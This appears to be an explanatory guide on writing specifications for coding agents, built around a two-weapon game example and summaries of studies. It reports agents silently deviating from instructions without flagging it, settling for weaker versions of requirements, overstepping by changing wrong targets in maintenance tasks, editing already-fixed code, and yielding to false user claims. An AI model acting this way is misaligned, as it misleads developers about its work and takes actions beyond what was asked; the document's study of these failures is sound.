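> Add a function that returns a weapon's average damage, including the Strength bonus. Strength should help the main hand more, so the main weapon (the sword, `weapons[1]`) adds the full bonus and the off-hand weapon (the dagger, `weapons[0]`) adds half. With a bonus of 4, the dagger should average 5.5 damage and the sword 8.5. Do not reorder `weapons` or change any other function.

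The request now uses the same names as the code, so the agent doesn't have to work out which entry is the off-hand weapon. But the developer has to open the file and check. If they write `weapons[1]` for the dagger from memory and the index is wrong, they will put a false premise into the request. Some repetition is useful because the name "dagger" and the expected damage would both conflict with the wrong index, which gives the agent a chance to notice the mistake.

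The request also states the desired behaviour and the reason for it. An agent that knows Strength should favour the main hand has grounds to question a result in which the dagger gains 4 damage and the sword gains 2. Stating the reason takes only a sentence, but an agent could treat a broad reason as permission to change other things.

The example has to give different answers under the two readings, so the total damage, which is the same under both, would not work. The developer has to work out the numbers by hand, and any mistake in them becomes part of the specification. Telling the agent to run the example and report the output is also worthwhile, since DeepSeek-V3 ignored an example 20 times out of 20.

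The last sentence specifies what must not change. It helps protect other functions that rely on the list's order, but it can also block a legitimate fix elsewhere. An agent may still ignore it, since agents in Tang and colleagues' logs often violated clear instructions.

This version leaves no doubt about which weapon gets half the bonus, but it doesn't cover every character. Someone with a Strength penalty of −2 could lose 1 or 2 points of damage with the dagger. A character with only a sword might have it at index 0, where the new rule would treat it as the off-hand weapon. The developer can settle such cases in a rule table:

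| Rule | Case | Strength added | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Main weapon, two weapons held | All of it | Sword, +4: 8.5 |
| R2 | Off-hand weapon, bonus of zero or more | Half, without rounding | Dagger, +3: 5.0 |
| R3 | Off-hand weapon, Strength penalty | The full penalty | Dagger, −2: 1.5 |
| R4 | Only one weapon held | All of it | Sword, +4: 8.5 |

The agent can help the developer find these cases. UT Austin recommends having it read the relevant code and tests before it edits anything, list the unclear cases and leave the choices to a person. The developer then puts the approved table in the coding request and asks for one test per rule, with a report that links each rule to its test and result. In the rate limiter example, the agent also searched for code that conflicted with the rules. It found a file that relied on every rejected request succeeding later, which is impossible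 if a request needs more than the maximum balance.

A table takes time to write, and someone has to decide every row. If nobody updates it when the rules change, a later agent may follow outdated rules. For a change with one obvious case, a sentence and an example are usually enough.

### Is a complete specification as long as the program?

The new request and its table are much longer than the function they describe. People often object to detailed specifications for this reason. A text that determines the output for every input has to include every decision in the program, so it will be about as long as the program, and the developer might as well write the code.

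This is a good argument against writing complete specifications, but a request only has to rule out the wrong programs an agent is likely to write. Nobody needs to tell the agent that a dagger shouldn't heal its target. In the 6 to 4 example, the agents' uncertainty was just under one bit, and replacing "second" with "off-hand" could remove nearly all of it.

*RealSWE* also suggests that a few well-chosen sentences matter more than length. Models did 3.8 to 6.1 points better with bug reports that stated the problem and the desired behaviour than with reports that stated the problem and miscellaneous details. Removing the miscellaneous details, the environment and the steps to reproduce the bug lowered their scores by only 1.8 points in total. The bare requests averaged 1,417 characters, or about 20 lines of text, while the correct changes averaged 134 lines of code. However, the models solved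 only 30% to 46% of the tasks from the bare requests and 34% to 54% from the original descriptions, so requests of either length were often not enough.

Knowing which sentences to add is harder, because the developer who wrote "second" didn't notice the other meaning. One way to find out is to give the same request to two or three separate agent sessions and run each version of the code on the same few inputs. This takes two or three times as much agent work, and matching results are only weak evidence that the request is clear, but a difference shows the developer what to clarify.

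In software with many special cases, such as a payroll system, the specification may well be almost as long as the code. It can still be worth writing, because a payroll expert can check a table of rules without being able to read the program. Formal specifications, which state the rules in mathematical logic, take more work still but allow stronger checks. Most changes need far less detail in the specification, because the existing code already settles many details, provided the agent finds and understands the relevant parts.

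## Having the agent read the existing design

A clear request can still produce the wrong code if the agent misunderstands the program it is changing. Suppose the developer of the two-weapon game asks for half Strength on "the off-hand weapon". The agent has to find out which entry in `weapons` is in the off hand, and the line `weapons = [dagger, sword]` doesn't show this. The answer is elsewhere in the program, but the agent may settle on a guess before looking there, a mistake that was the most common cause of wrong diagnoses in Tang and colleagues' logs.

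### Misleading names

A developer almost made a mistake of this kind in a program that reads replays of the strategy game StarCraft II. The program had to track which buildings a player had selected so that it could tell which building would train each unit the player ordered. Replay files record changes to the selection, and each change has a type, such as `Mask` or `ZeroIndices`.

The developer had written similar code for another replay format the day before and based the plan for the new code on that experience. In the plan, `ZeroIndices` meant that there were zero positions to remove. The developer asked Claude to implement the plan. Claude read the decoding library's source code and found that `ZeroIndices` means "keep exactly these positions and drop the rest".

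Suppose a player has selected a barracks, a factory and a starport, at positions 0, 1 and 2. The file then contains `ZeroIndices` with the positions 0 and 2. The player now has only the barracks and the starport selected, but the planned code would have kept all three. If the list is empty, the player has nothing selected, but the planned code would again have kept everything.

The plan also treated the contents of `Mask` as a number, when they are an array of bits, and included a type of change that exists only in the other format. The test replays all came from games between bots, which contain almost nothing but `ZeroIndices` changes (56,000 to 109,000 per game). Games between people also contain about 1,800 `Mask` changes. The developer therefore expected that the planned code would have worked on every test replay but assigned orders to the wrong buildings in games between people, without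 any error message.

That prediction is hard to reconcile with the details, because a misread `ZeroIndices` should have caused problems in bot games too. Nobody ran the planned code, so it's unclear exactly what would have failed. But a wrong selection is still a valid list of buildings, so this misreading would not have crashed the program.

In this case a person trusted the name and the agent checked it, but models also depend heavily on names. *When Names Disappear* (2025) describes a model that correctly summarized a program's purpose, but could only describe the code line by line after the researchers replaced the names with meaningless ones without changing what the program did.

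A wrong name can be worse than a meaningless one because it gives the model a false hint. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) found that a model reconstructing deliberately scrambled code kept names that were plausible but wrong. It also cites an experiment on older models in which misleading names did more harm than random strings.

In *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents*, Balepur, Tomlinson and Schnabel (2026) tested whether agents can recognize equivalent code that looks different. They generated pairs of classes (bundles of data and the functions that use it) that did nearly the same calculations, then renamed variables, reordered lines and rewrote sums. The agent had to move the shared logic into one place and leave only the real differences behind. Accuracy fell as the classes grew from 5 to 200 lines. With 50-line classes, agents improved most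 when the researchers left out the renaming, which suggests that they may rely on superficial cues such as variable names.

Agents still preserved the program's behaviour in over 90% of cases. They usually failed by leaving too much code separate, which is safe if the aim is to tidy up. An agent that has to change a rule can't rely on this, because it must decide which weapon the rule applies to.

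### Requirements that the request leaves out

In *SWE-RPG*, Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents recover implicit requirements. They collected 163 real changes (113 bug fixes and 50 new features) from 31 Python and Java projects. They also interviewed ten experienced engineers about what they need to know before they start coding and which omissions most often lead to wrong implementations. From the answers they derived six kinds of implicit requirement. The examples below come from the two-weapon game.

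| Kind | Average number per task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional intent | 1.21 | Whether the rule also covers thrown weapons |
| Business semantics | 0.60 | What counts as an off-hand weapon |
| Technical context | 0.72 | Which version of the game engine the code must run on |
| Interfaces and protocols | 0.99 | Whether other code expects damage as a whole number |
| Code structure and naming | 0.47 | Which file damage functions belong in |
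| Data-structure semantics | 0.54 | Which hand each position in `weapons` stands for |

Language-model agents found these requirements by comparing each original request with the change the project eventually accepted and writing down what the request had left out. Two of the researchers checked every entry.

One task comes from OpenRefine, a program for cleaning up tables of data. A user reported that importing tab-separated files removed spaces at the ends of values even with trimming turned off. The request didn't mention that comma-separated files had to keep their current behaviour. The same importer handles both formats, so an agent could easily change the behaviour for both.

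The agents worked alone and had nobody to ask. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then read the record of each run and judged whether the agent had covered each implicit requirement. It agreed with people on 96% of a sample of 50 judgments. For failed runs, it also identified the earliest stage where the agent went wrong, and it matched people in 46 of 50 cases.

Zhou and colleagues tested Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode with six models each. The agents solved 31.5% of the tasks on average. Depending on the combination of agent and model, between 24.5% and 46.0% of runs failed because the agent missed a requirement, and for most combinations this was the largest group of failures. Agents were best at recovering the intent and scope of a change, and worse at recovering how the existing code is built. Claude Code was weakest on code structure and naming, where it covered 54.2% of the requirements.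 Codex covered 42.0% of the requirements in that category and 41.9% of those about data structures, the category that includes the two-weapon error.

These results probably overstate how much missed requirements matter compared with other mistakes. The judge assigned each failure to the earliest stage where something went wrong, so if an agent missed a requirement and also wrote a serious bug, only the missed requirement counted. The judge also worked from the record of the run, so an agent that followed a convention without mentioning it may not have received credit.

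The share also depends on the harness. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved about 40% of the tasks in both Codex and Claude Code, but missed requirements accounted for 26.4% of its runs in Codex and 40.5% in Claude Code.

### Guessing how a program stores its data

Chacón Sartori (2026), in *The Specification Gap*, removed information about a program's data step by step to see how this affected agents' work. Each of the 51 tasks required writing a Python class. In one condition, a single agent wrote the whole class. In the other, two agents each wrote half of the functions without seeing each other's work. The table gives the average share of tests that the finished class passed.

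| Level | What the agents received | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Full descriptions with examples | 88.6% | 58.2% |
| L1 | Full descriptions without examples | 77.8% | 43.0% |
| L2 | Short descriptions, without data structures or special cases | 66.0% | 36.5% |
| L3 | Only the functions' names and parameters | 55.8% | 24.6% |

For example, a short description might refer only to publishing positions, while the full one specifies that the agent should add a job to "the job_listings list".

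One of the tasks was a class for student records. One agent stored the students in a list, and the other wrote code for a dictionary, which looks up entries by a key such as a name. Each half made sense by itself, but the combined class failed all 31 tests. This conflict came from the experiment's instructions, under which one agent was to prefer lists and the other dictionaries. The size of the gap between one agent and two is therefore a poor guide to ordinary projects, where two agents may well make the same choice.

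Chacón Sartori then gave both halves to a third agent to merge. When this agent had only names and parameters to go on, the merged classes passed 52.7% of the tests. Adding an automatic report of the conflicts didn't improve the pass rate, because the report didn't show which half was right. Providing the full descriptions raised the pass rate to 88.9%, about the same as a single agent. The merging agent may have rewritten much of the code from those descriptions, so this doesn't show that a good description can repair any pair of incompatible changes.

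A follow-up experiment, more relevant to a developer with one agent, measured the effect of hiding the constructor, the function that sets up a class's data. It used a single agent with no instruction to prefer lists or dictionaries. In the student class, the constructor contains one line, `self.students = {}`, which creates an empty dictionary. Hiding the constructor lowered the average score from 72.3% to 61.1%. Even with full descriptions and examples, the score dropped from 88.4% to 81.1%. A coding agent that never opens the file where a program sets up its data also has to guess how the data is stored. The experiment used Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, and newer models may guess better.

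### Can an agent recover the whole design?

In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) argued that part of any program's design exists only in its programmers' heads. He called this knowledge their theory of the program. Programmers who have it can explain how each part of the code relates to the real world and why it was written that way, and they can see how a new demand fits into the existing design. Naur thought code and documents could never fully express this theory.

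His main example is a compiler. Group A had written a good one, and group B wanted to extend it for a slightly larger language. Group B had the annotated code, full documentation and written discussions of the design. Even so, in several major cases group B ignored features that the documentation discussed at length and proposed patches that would have destroyed the compiler's simplicity. Group A noticed at once and suggested simple solutions that used the existing structure. Other programmers later took over without group A's help. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

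Naur concluded that rebuilding a program's theory from its documentation alone is "strictly impossible", and that a new team should usually discard the old code and start again. Extending a program well means recognizing which new demands resemble the ones it already handles. Naur believed no set of rules could define this resemblance, so nobody could write it down for a successor.

*A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) applies this argument to coding agents. If Naur is right, the model can't acquire the theory, and the programmer has to keep it. The paper proposes literate programming, in which programmers write a program as an explanation for human readers and embed the code in it. Supporters of literate programming believe that well-written prose can convey the theory.

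Most old programs have no such prose, but they contain other evidence. A function's callers, the places in the program that use it, show what the rest of the code expects from it. Tests record expected results, and the version history may include a message explaining why somebody put the dagger first. An agent can search all of this in minutes, which group B could not do.

Naur's example is still a warning, because group B misjudged the design despite having good documentation. But group B failed at a harder task than avoiding a specification error. Which hand index 0 stands for is a fact, and some of the code must depend on it for the program to work. The reasons behind a design are harder to recover. If the game rounds damage down in one place and up in another, the agent can't tell from the code whether the difference is deliberate or a mistake. Naur's argument is strongest for questions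 like this, and the agent should ask a person about them.

### Listing the facts and checking the callers

Before the agent edits anything, the developer can give it an instruction like this:

> List every fact about the existing design that your change relies on, with the file and line that support it. Then find the other code that uses the same data or functions, and report anything that contradicts those facts. If you find no support for a fact, mark it as unconfirmed.

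A file and line let the developer check a claim in a few seconds. They don't make it true. An agent that has misread the two-weapon request could cite `weapons = [dagger, sword]` as evidence that the sword is the second weapon. The line is real and the sword is the second entry, but the line doesn't show which hand holds it. The agent therefore also has to look at the code that uses the list. In the game, a search for `weapons` finds these two functions:

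```python
# combat.py
58  def attack_with_both(target):
59      strike(target, weapons[1], penalty=0)
60      strike(target, weapons[0], penalty=OFF_HAND_PENALTY)

# inventory.py
23  def hold_one_weapon(weapon):
24      weapons[:] = [weapon]       # replaces the whole list
```

On line 60, the game applies the off-hand penalty to `weapons[0]`, so the dagger is the off-hand weapon and the condition `index == 1` in the agent's first version is wrong.

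The second function confirms that a single weapon is also at index 0, which is the case behind rule R4 in the developer's table. The new function therefore has to check that the character holds two weapons before it treats index 0 as the off hand.

`OFF_HAND_PENALTY` is also just a name, and the `ZeroIndices` case shows how a name can mislead. The agent should check an important fact against a second piece of evidence that doesn't depend on the same name. Here it could start the game, put a dagger in the character's off hand and print the list.

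The agent can then write a short glossary that connects the developer's words to the code:

| Developer's words | In the code | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Off-hand weapon, "second weapon" | `weapons[0]`, but only if the character holds two | `combat.py`, line 60 |
| Main weapon | `weapons[1]` with two weapons, `weapons[0]` with one | `combat.py`, line 59; `inventory.py`, line 24 |

The developer should read the left-hand column especially carefully. The agent can learn from the code that `weapons[0]` is in the off hand, but only the developer knows that "second weapon" meant the off-hand one. A glossary shows the developer the agent's guess in a line or two, before the agent writes any code. The agent can also list the request's unstated assumptions, but it often can't confirm them from the existing code.

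Counting the files the agent opened can't replace this check, because an agent can read many files without understanding them. Balepur and colleagues found that on SWE-bench Verified, agents made slightly more calls to read and analyze code in the runs that failed (a correlation of −0.20 with success). This doesn't mean that reading hurts, since harder tasks probably require more of it.

The evidence for the procedure is indirect. Agents often miss facts about structure and data, and hiding one small function from them lowers their scores, so making them look for such facts should help. For a typo or a new button label, writing the list would take longer than making the change.

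### Do project instruction files help?

Without a record of these facts, the agent has to find them again in the next session. Many projects record them in a file called `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, which the agent's harness loads at the start of a session. According to *Agent READMEs* (2025), these files hold things like test commands, coding conventions and notes on the program's architecture. One of the paper's examples, from a Python library for bioinformatics, is only 21 lines long.

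Current evidence suggests that the files change how agents work but do little to increase the share of tasks they solve. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agent and model combinations on 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written such files. The files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, which could easily be chance. Files the agents wrote themselves lowered it by 2%, which could also be chance, and raised the cost by 23%.

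The agents did follow the instructions. They used `uv`, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. But overviews of the project did not help them find the relevant code sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting the files to requirements that an agent can't find elsewhere in the project, such as unusual conventions.

The files may have had little to add to the study's tasks. Many of the original requests were too vague to test, so the researchers had a model rewrite them to include the expected behaviour and a precise specification. A file could matter more when a developer types a one-sentence request, because that leaves out much more.

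*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) used the original descriptions of the changes and also found no clear effect. Claude Code passed 53.3% of its runs without the project's context file and 55.6% with it, while Codex passed 58.8% without it and 56.9% with it. The study had only 17 tasks, and Khatri estimates that detecting a 10-point difference would take 120 to 200 tasks.

Khatri also examined runs that narrowly failed and concluded that the agents lacked skill rather than knowledge of the project. In one run, the agent should have renewed a login token before it expired, but it wrote code that tried again after a failure. An instruction could have prevented this only if somebody had foreseen the task. The missing facts tend to be specific to one change, so a general guide written in advance seldom contains them. This may explain why Zhou and colleagues found so many missed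 requirements while Khatri found so little benefit from the files.

A specific warning can save time, though. The file for opshin, a compiler that is one of Khatri's projects, includes a warning that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. With that warning, Claude Code ran the full set 2.4 times per run instead of 3.7 and finished in about a quarter less time. This result comes from only five tasks, and Codex did not get faster.

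The rule about the two weapons belongs in such a file because it is easy to get wrong and will matter for every later change to combat:

> If a character holds two weapons, `weapons[0]` is in the off hand and `weapons[1]` in the main hand. A single weapon is always at `weapons[0]`. See `attack_with_both` in `combat.py`.

The entry refers to a function instead of a line number because line numbers change with almost every edit. But if somebody later reverses the list, the entry will be wrong, and every new session will start from a false premise. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends maintaining these files as carefully as configuration, and mentions a library of agent skills whose README contained three inconsistent counts. Whoever changes the order of `weapons` should have to update the entry in the same commit.

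The developer also needs to know whether the agent loads the file. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that they load such files differently. OpenCode looks for `AGENTS.md`, `CLAUDE.md` and `CONTEXT.md` and uses the first name it finds, so a rule in one of the others may have no effect. Mistral Vibe loads an `AGENTS.md` in a subfolder only when the agent reads a file there. To check, the developer can start a new session, tell the agent not to open any files, and ask which hand `weapons[0]` is in.

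## Asking or guessing when a request is unclear

An agent can't answer every question by reading the code. Suppose the developer of the two-weapon game has checked the new damage function and now asks the agent to "use it in combat". The agent finds two places where the game calculates damage, one for strikes and one for throws. The game currently adds the full Strength bonus to a thrown dagger's damage, whichever hand throws it. If the throwing code calls the new function, a dagger thrown from the off hand will do 5.5 damage instead of 7.5. Rule R2 gives the off-hand weapon half the bonus, but it doesn't mention throws, and the developer may never have thought about them.

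The agent may miss the gap and use the new function in both places. If it notices, it can ask the developer, pick one behaviour and report the choice, or pick one without reporting it. In the logs of real sessions, agents rarely asked.

### Why a guess looks like certainty

Code can implement only one interpretation of an unclear request. An agent that is 55% sure that throws should get half the bonus writes the same line as an agent that is 99% sure, so the code doesn't show how unsure the agent was. Readers can see that doubt only if the agent records it, for example in a comment or the final report.

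*AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) calls an assumption implicit if the request doesn't state it, the code behaves as if it were true, and a different choice would also satisfy the request but produce noticeably different behaviour. In one example, the request is to find two numbers in a list that add up to a target. GPT-4o's seven-line solution returns the numbers' positions instead of the numbers, stops at the first pair it finds, and returns an empty list if there is no pair. A developer reading the code can't tell which of these choices came from the request. Wu examined generated code for 180 loosely worded tasks and found at least two implicit assumptions in the code for every task, with an average of 3.8.

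In *Agentic AI for Gravitational Wave Data Analysis* (Inguglia, 2026), Claude Code and Codex received the same instructions but made different choices without flagging them. They worked with simulated data from the Einstein Telescope, a planned gravitational-wave detector. Each agent added 100 simulated signals from merging black holes to detector noise and then searched for them. The search counted a signal as detected if its signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), its strength compared with the noise, was above 8.

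The instructions for the second run specified signals with "SNR in [7,50]". Codex drew the signal strengths from that range and detected 99 of 100, missing one whose SNR of 7.97 was just below the detection threshold. Claude Code used a range of 8 to 48 instead and detected all 100. Neither agent pointed out that the requested range started below the threshold.

Both results look reasonable, but Claude Code left out the weakest signals requested, so someone who saw only its perfect score could wrongly conclude that the search works well on them. Inguglia calls the instruction ambiguous, although its literal meaning seems clear. Claude Code probably took the 7 for a mistake and corrected it, as Inguglia also suggests. Each agent did this run only once, so the results don't show how either usually behaves.

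The agents differed in a similar way in the first run, where the instructions numbered the signal files from 1 to 100 but the files on disk ran from 0 to 99. Claude Code fixed this and two other mismatches without reporting them, and finished in 3.4 minutes. Codex reported each mismatch, corrected it and restarted that part of the work, and took 15.9 minutes in total. Claude Code's silent corrections were right in this case and saved time, but they left the instructions wrong for whoever uses them next.

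### Settling for a weaker version

Sometimes an agent considers the behaviour the developer asked for and then decides on something else. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, call this specification satisficing. The economist Herbert Simon used "satisficing" for choosing an option that is good enough. In Wang and Zhang's definition, the agent

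1. considers a choice that meets a requirement in the task description,
2. commits to another choice that does not meet it, and
3. accepts that second choice because it would meet the requirement under premises of the agent's own, which the task description doesn't support.

One task concerns cattrs, a Python library that converts plain data into structured objects. If some fields fail to convert, a new function should repair them with new data "while preserving structured fields", meaning the fields that had converted correctly. The agent first considered applying the new data only to the failed fields, but then chose to merge all the data, which could overwrite the good fields too. It called this "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable" in its reasoning. The code failed two of the 69 tests.

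Wang and Zhang sorted the agents' reasons into four types. The examples here are from the two-weapon game, and the counts are for two models on the same 113 programming tasks.

| Reason | Example | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| The requirement could mean something else | "Without rounding" applies to the bonus, so the total can still be rounded | 36 | 77 |
| The case will not arise | No character has a Strength penalty, so rule R3 needs no code | 22 | 95 |
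| A weaker version is enough | 5 damage is close enough to 5.5 | 19 | 32 |
| The requirement conflicts with another | The screen shows whole numbers, so "without rounding" has to give way | 13 | 23 |

GPT-5.6 Luna reported at least one such choice in 61 of the 113 tasks, and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 105. The agents made these reports before writing any code, and the counts include cases where an agent was still undecided, so many of the choices might never have reached the finished program. Two other language models classified the reports, and a researcher checked only the cases where those models disagreed.

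The usual remedy is to ask the agent to review its work for mistakes, but an agent that has accepted a choice doesn't regard it as a mistake. Wang and Zhang's method, SATISFIX, therefore interrupts the agent just before it starts coding. It sends a message written as if it came from the people who wrote the task and may revise it, asking where the agent has concluded that a requirement could be handled differently, what it plans to do and why. It then sends a second message to retract the claim, apologize for it and confirm that the task hasn't changed. The agent then lists alternatives to each choice, checks them against the task description and starts coding.

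This raised GPT-5.6 Luna's share of solved tasks from 44.3% to 50.2%, averaged over four runs. DeepSeek V4 Flash's share rose from 53.3% to 57.1%. But on the 36 tasks where DeepSeek reconsidered three or more of these choices, it solved fewer with the method (44.4%) than without it (54.2%). Its plan may have relied on so many of them that reopening them all at once did more harm than good.

The wording of the question seems to matter. When Wang and Zhang asked the agent directly whether it planned to depart from a requirement, without the story about the task's authors, it solved 43.4% of the tasks, the same as with no question. The full method scored 49.6% in the comparable run. The difference is only seven tasks, and each figure comes from a single run, so the experiment needs repeating. A developer could try an honest version, such as "Which parts of my request would have to change to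 match what you plan to do?", though nobody has tested whether that works as well.

### Do agents notice that something is missing?

To get help from a question, an agent has to detect the gap, ask about it and then use the answer. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, tested these steps separately. They had GPT-4o shorten the 500 problem reports in SWE-bench Verified, leaving out much of the detail, and gave agents the reports under three conditions:

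- Full: the agent received the original report.
- Hidden: it received the short version and worked alone.
- Interaction: it received the short version and had to question a simulated user, another model that knew the original report and answered only from it.

Asking questions helped every model, raising scores by up to 74% over the Hidden condition. Claude Sonnet 4 recovered the most, reaching 89% of its score with the full report. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80%, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 3.1 54%. Llama asked broad questions, such as whether any workarounds existed, and got little information from the replies. Qwen 3 Coder got useful answers but didn't always use them. Even after the user told it which files to change, it searched the project for them.

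The instructions in this part of the study required the agents to ask questions. Without that requirement, they almost never asked, so Vijayvargiya and colleagues ran a second test in which each agent received either the full or the short report and could decide whether to ask. A neutral instruction only mentioned that the agent could ask questions if anything was unclear, while a strong one said that questions were critical to success. The table lists results for the neutral instruction first and the strong one second.

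| Model | Did not ask about a short report | Asked about a full report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% → 18% | 8% → 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% → 10% | 0% → 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% → 66% | 0% → 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% → 94% | 30% → 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% → 6% | 46% → 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% → 100% | 0% → 0% |

Only Claude Sonnet 4 improved on both measures. Encouraging questions made Sonnet 3.5 ask about many reports that were already complete, and Llama asked about nearly everything. DeepSeek asked less when the instruction stressed the importance of questions, and Qwen never asked at all. An instruction such as "ask if anything is unclear" can therefore affect models very differently, and a developer should test it on a few clear and unclear requests before relying on it.

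These gaps should have been easy to spot because the short reports had lost more code snippets and error messages than real vague reports usually do. A phrase like "the second weapon", by contrast, looks complete. The simulated user was probably also more cooperative than a busy developer. On the other hand, all of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models on 100 tasks derived from jobs that had each paid at least $4,000 on Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work. The tasks involve building new software, so the agent has less existing code to consult than when it changes an old program. The agent first questions a simulated client who knows the full requirements, for as many rounds as it likes. The researchers then make two copies of the conversation. In one, the agent builds the software. In the other, it answers questions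 about what the client wants. Using separate copies prevents these questions from giving the agent hints for the coding.

GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5% on the questions, but only 67% of its programs passed all their tests. The other eight models did worse on both measures, and the weakest passed 39% of the tasks. Part of the gap arises because a task has about five of these requirements and one serious error is enough to fail it. An agent that had an 87.5% chance of understanding each requirement, independently of the others, would understand all five only about half the time (0.875⁵ ≈ 0.51).

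Models that scored higher on the questions also built more working programs (a correlation of 0.89). The correlation doesn't show how much the clarification contributed, since a stronger model is likely to be better at both. The agents also had instructions to clarify important details, so the scores are weak evidence of whether they would have asked otherwise.

### Which questions are worth asking

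More questions don't necessarily produce better code. In *Ambig-SWE*, Qwen 3 Coder asked roughly six questions per task and Claude Sonnet 4 roughly four, but they learned nearly the same amount. The Claude Sonnet models usually explored the project first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. Qwen and DeepSeek asked immediately, including about details that were in the code.

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a small model, CLARITI, to choose its questions more carefully. It asks them all in one round before another model starts coding. Training rewarded questions that were likely to help with the task and that the user could answer. On incomplete problem reports, its questions led to about the same success rate as those from the much larger GPT-5 (36.8%), but it asked an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1.

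The CLARITI study removed different kinds of detail from 700 reports to find out which information helps most. Overall, the coding model's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. An error message or a description of the failure was the best predictor of success, followed by guidance on how to make the change. The expected behaviour ranked lower, whereas Kim and colleagues found that the desired behaviour was the most valuable detail for bug fixes. The CLARITI ranking is uncertain because the estimates overlap. Its coding model was also fairly weak and had only 30 steps per task, so it may have needed an error message to find the right file, which a stronger agent can often find without one.

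Users could generally answer questions about things they had seen, but not about the program's internals. "What URL appears in the error message?" is therefore a better question than "What internal error handling logic failed?" The developer of the two-weapon game may not remember how the throwing code calculates damage, but can easily say whether a thrown dagger should do 5.5 or 7.5 damage.

Follow-up questions can also be useful. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) removed goals or technical conditions from short programming problems, or replaced exact terms with vague ones. Eleven agents could then question a scripted user. The best agent, GPT5-Coder, identified 66% of the missing conditions in its first reply and recovered 95% by the end of the conversation. It averaged 1.5 turns to clear up each condition, while the slowest agent averaged 2.4.

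### Guessing when a mistake is hard to undo

An agent that deletes the wrong database can halt a company's operations. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 69 kinds of maintenance task, such as deleting old branches of a project or restarting a service. They wrote 32 versions of each instruction, 2,208 in total, which differed in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified its target, and how much damage a mistake could do. For example, an instruction might name a branch exactly or say only "the old one" when several branches matched. The environment and the correct action stayed the same, and a program checked what the agent had changed.

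Across five combinations of agent and model, the agents overstepped in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs, by changing the wrong thing or doing more than the task required. They took no action in many runs, and when they did act, they overstepped 55.8% to 67.8% of the time.

How precisely the instruction identified the target made the biggest difference. When it named the target exactly, 67.9% of the agents' actions were correct and stayed within bounds. With the vaguest references, this fell to 8.6%. The agents still acted in 59.5% of those runs, usually by choosing a plausible target from what they could see. Unclear wording about the action did less harm. "The second weapon gets half Strength" has the more dangerous kind of ambiguity, because it is clear about the action but not the target.

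The agents acted almost as often when a mistake would have spread to a shared or live system (64.0% of runs) as when it would have stayed contained (65.5%). A careful person would hesitate far more when the damage could spread.

How often an agent asked depended on both the model and the harness. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 44.5% of runs in Claude Code, and DeepSeek-V4 in only 1.7%. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex but 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after an analysis or a trial run. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by giving the model a dedicated tool for it.

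The test was deliberately harsh. Only one of the 32 versions of each task was fully explicit, and the agents ran without the confirmation prompts that would normally appear before risky commands. But those prompts may protect people less than they seem to. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of them. Most of these approvals may well be correct, but users who approve prompts all day are likely to stop reading them.

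### When the request assumes something false

A request can also be clear but wrong. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) asked agents to fix 200 problems that had already been fixed, so the right response was to leave the code alone. Five recent models, tested across four harnesses, changed it anyway in 35% to 65% of cases, not counting changes to tests and documents. The paper attributes this to an action bias. The research group, ETH SRI, also describes a test on 235 other problems in which no model, including Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-5.4 in Codex, left the code alone significantly more than half the time.

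Telling the agents to reproduce the problem before changing anything helped, but it also tended to make them stop early when a problem was only partly fixed. The instruction should therefore ask the agent to check every part of the reported behaviour, instead of concluding from one example that the problem is gone.

Agents differ in whether they contradict a user who is wrong. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026), a user insists on a claim that the project's documentation contradicts. Codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash accepted the claim every time without mentioning the contradiction. Claude Code never did this, and neither did Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 or Kimi K3 in OpenCode. With only six replies per agent, the exact rates are uncertain, but the contrast is large.

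Agents can damage working code by acting on false complaints. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents edited their code after 56% to 80% of mistaken complaints, depending on the model. When they first had to record which claims they had tested, they edited it after 23% to 50%. This record gives the agent a reason to ask the user for a failing case instead of rewriting code that passes.

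Outdated project instructions are another source of false premises. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) reports an experiment with `AGENTS.md` files that contradicted the existing code. Normally, the agents' choices matched the code about 4% of the time. One added sentence raised this to 91.4%, and the agents reported the conflicts they found in all 160 runs. Without that sentence, Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those.

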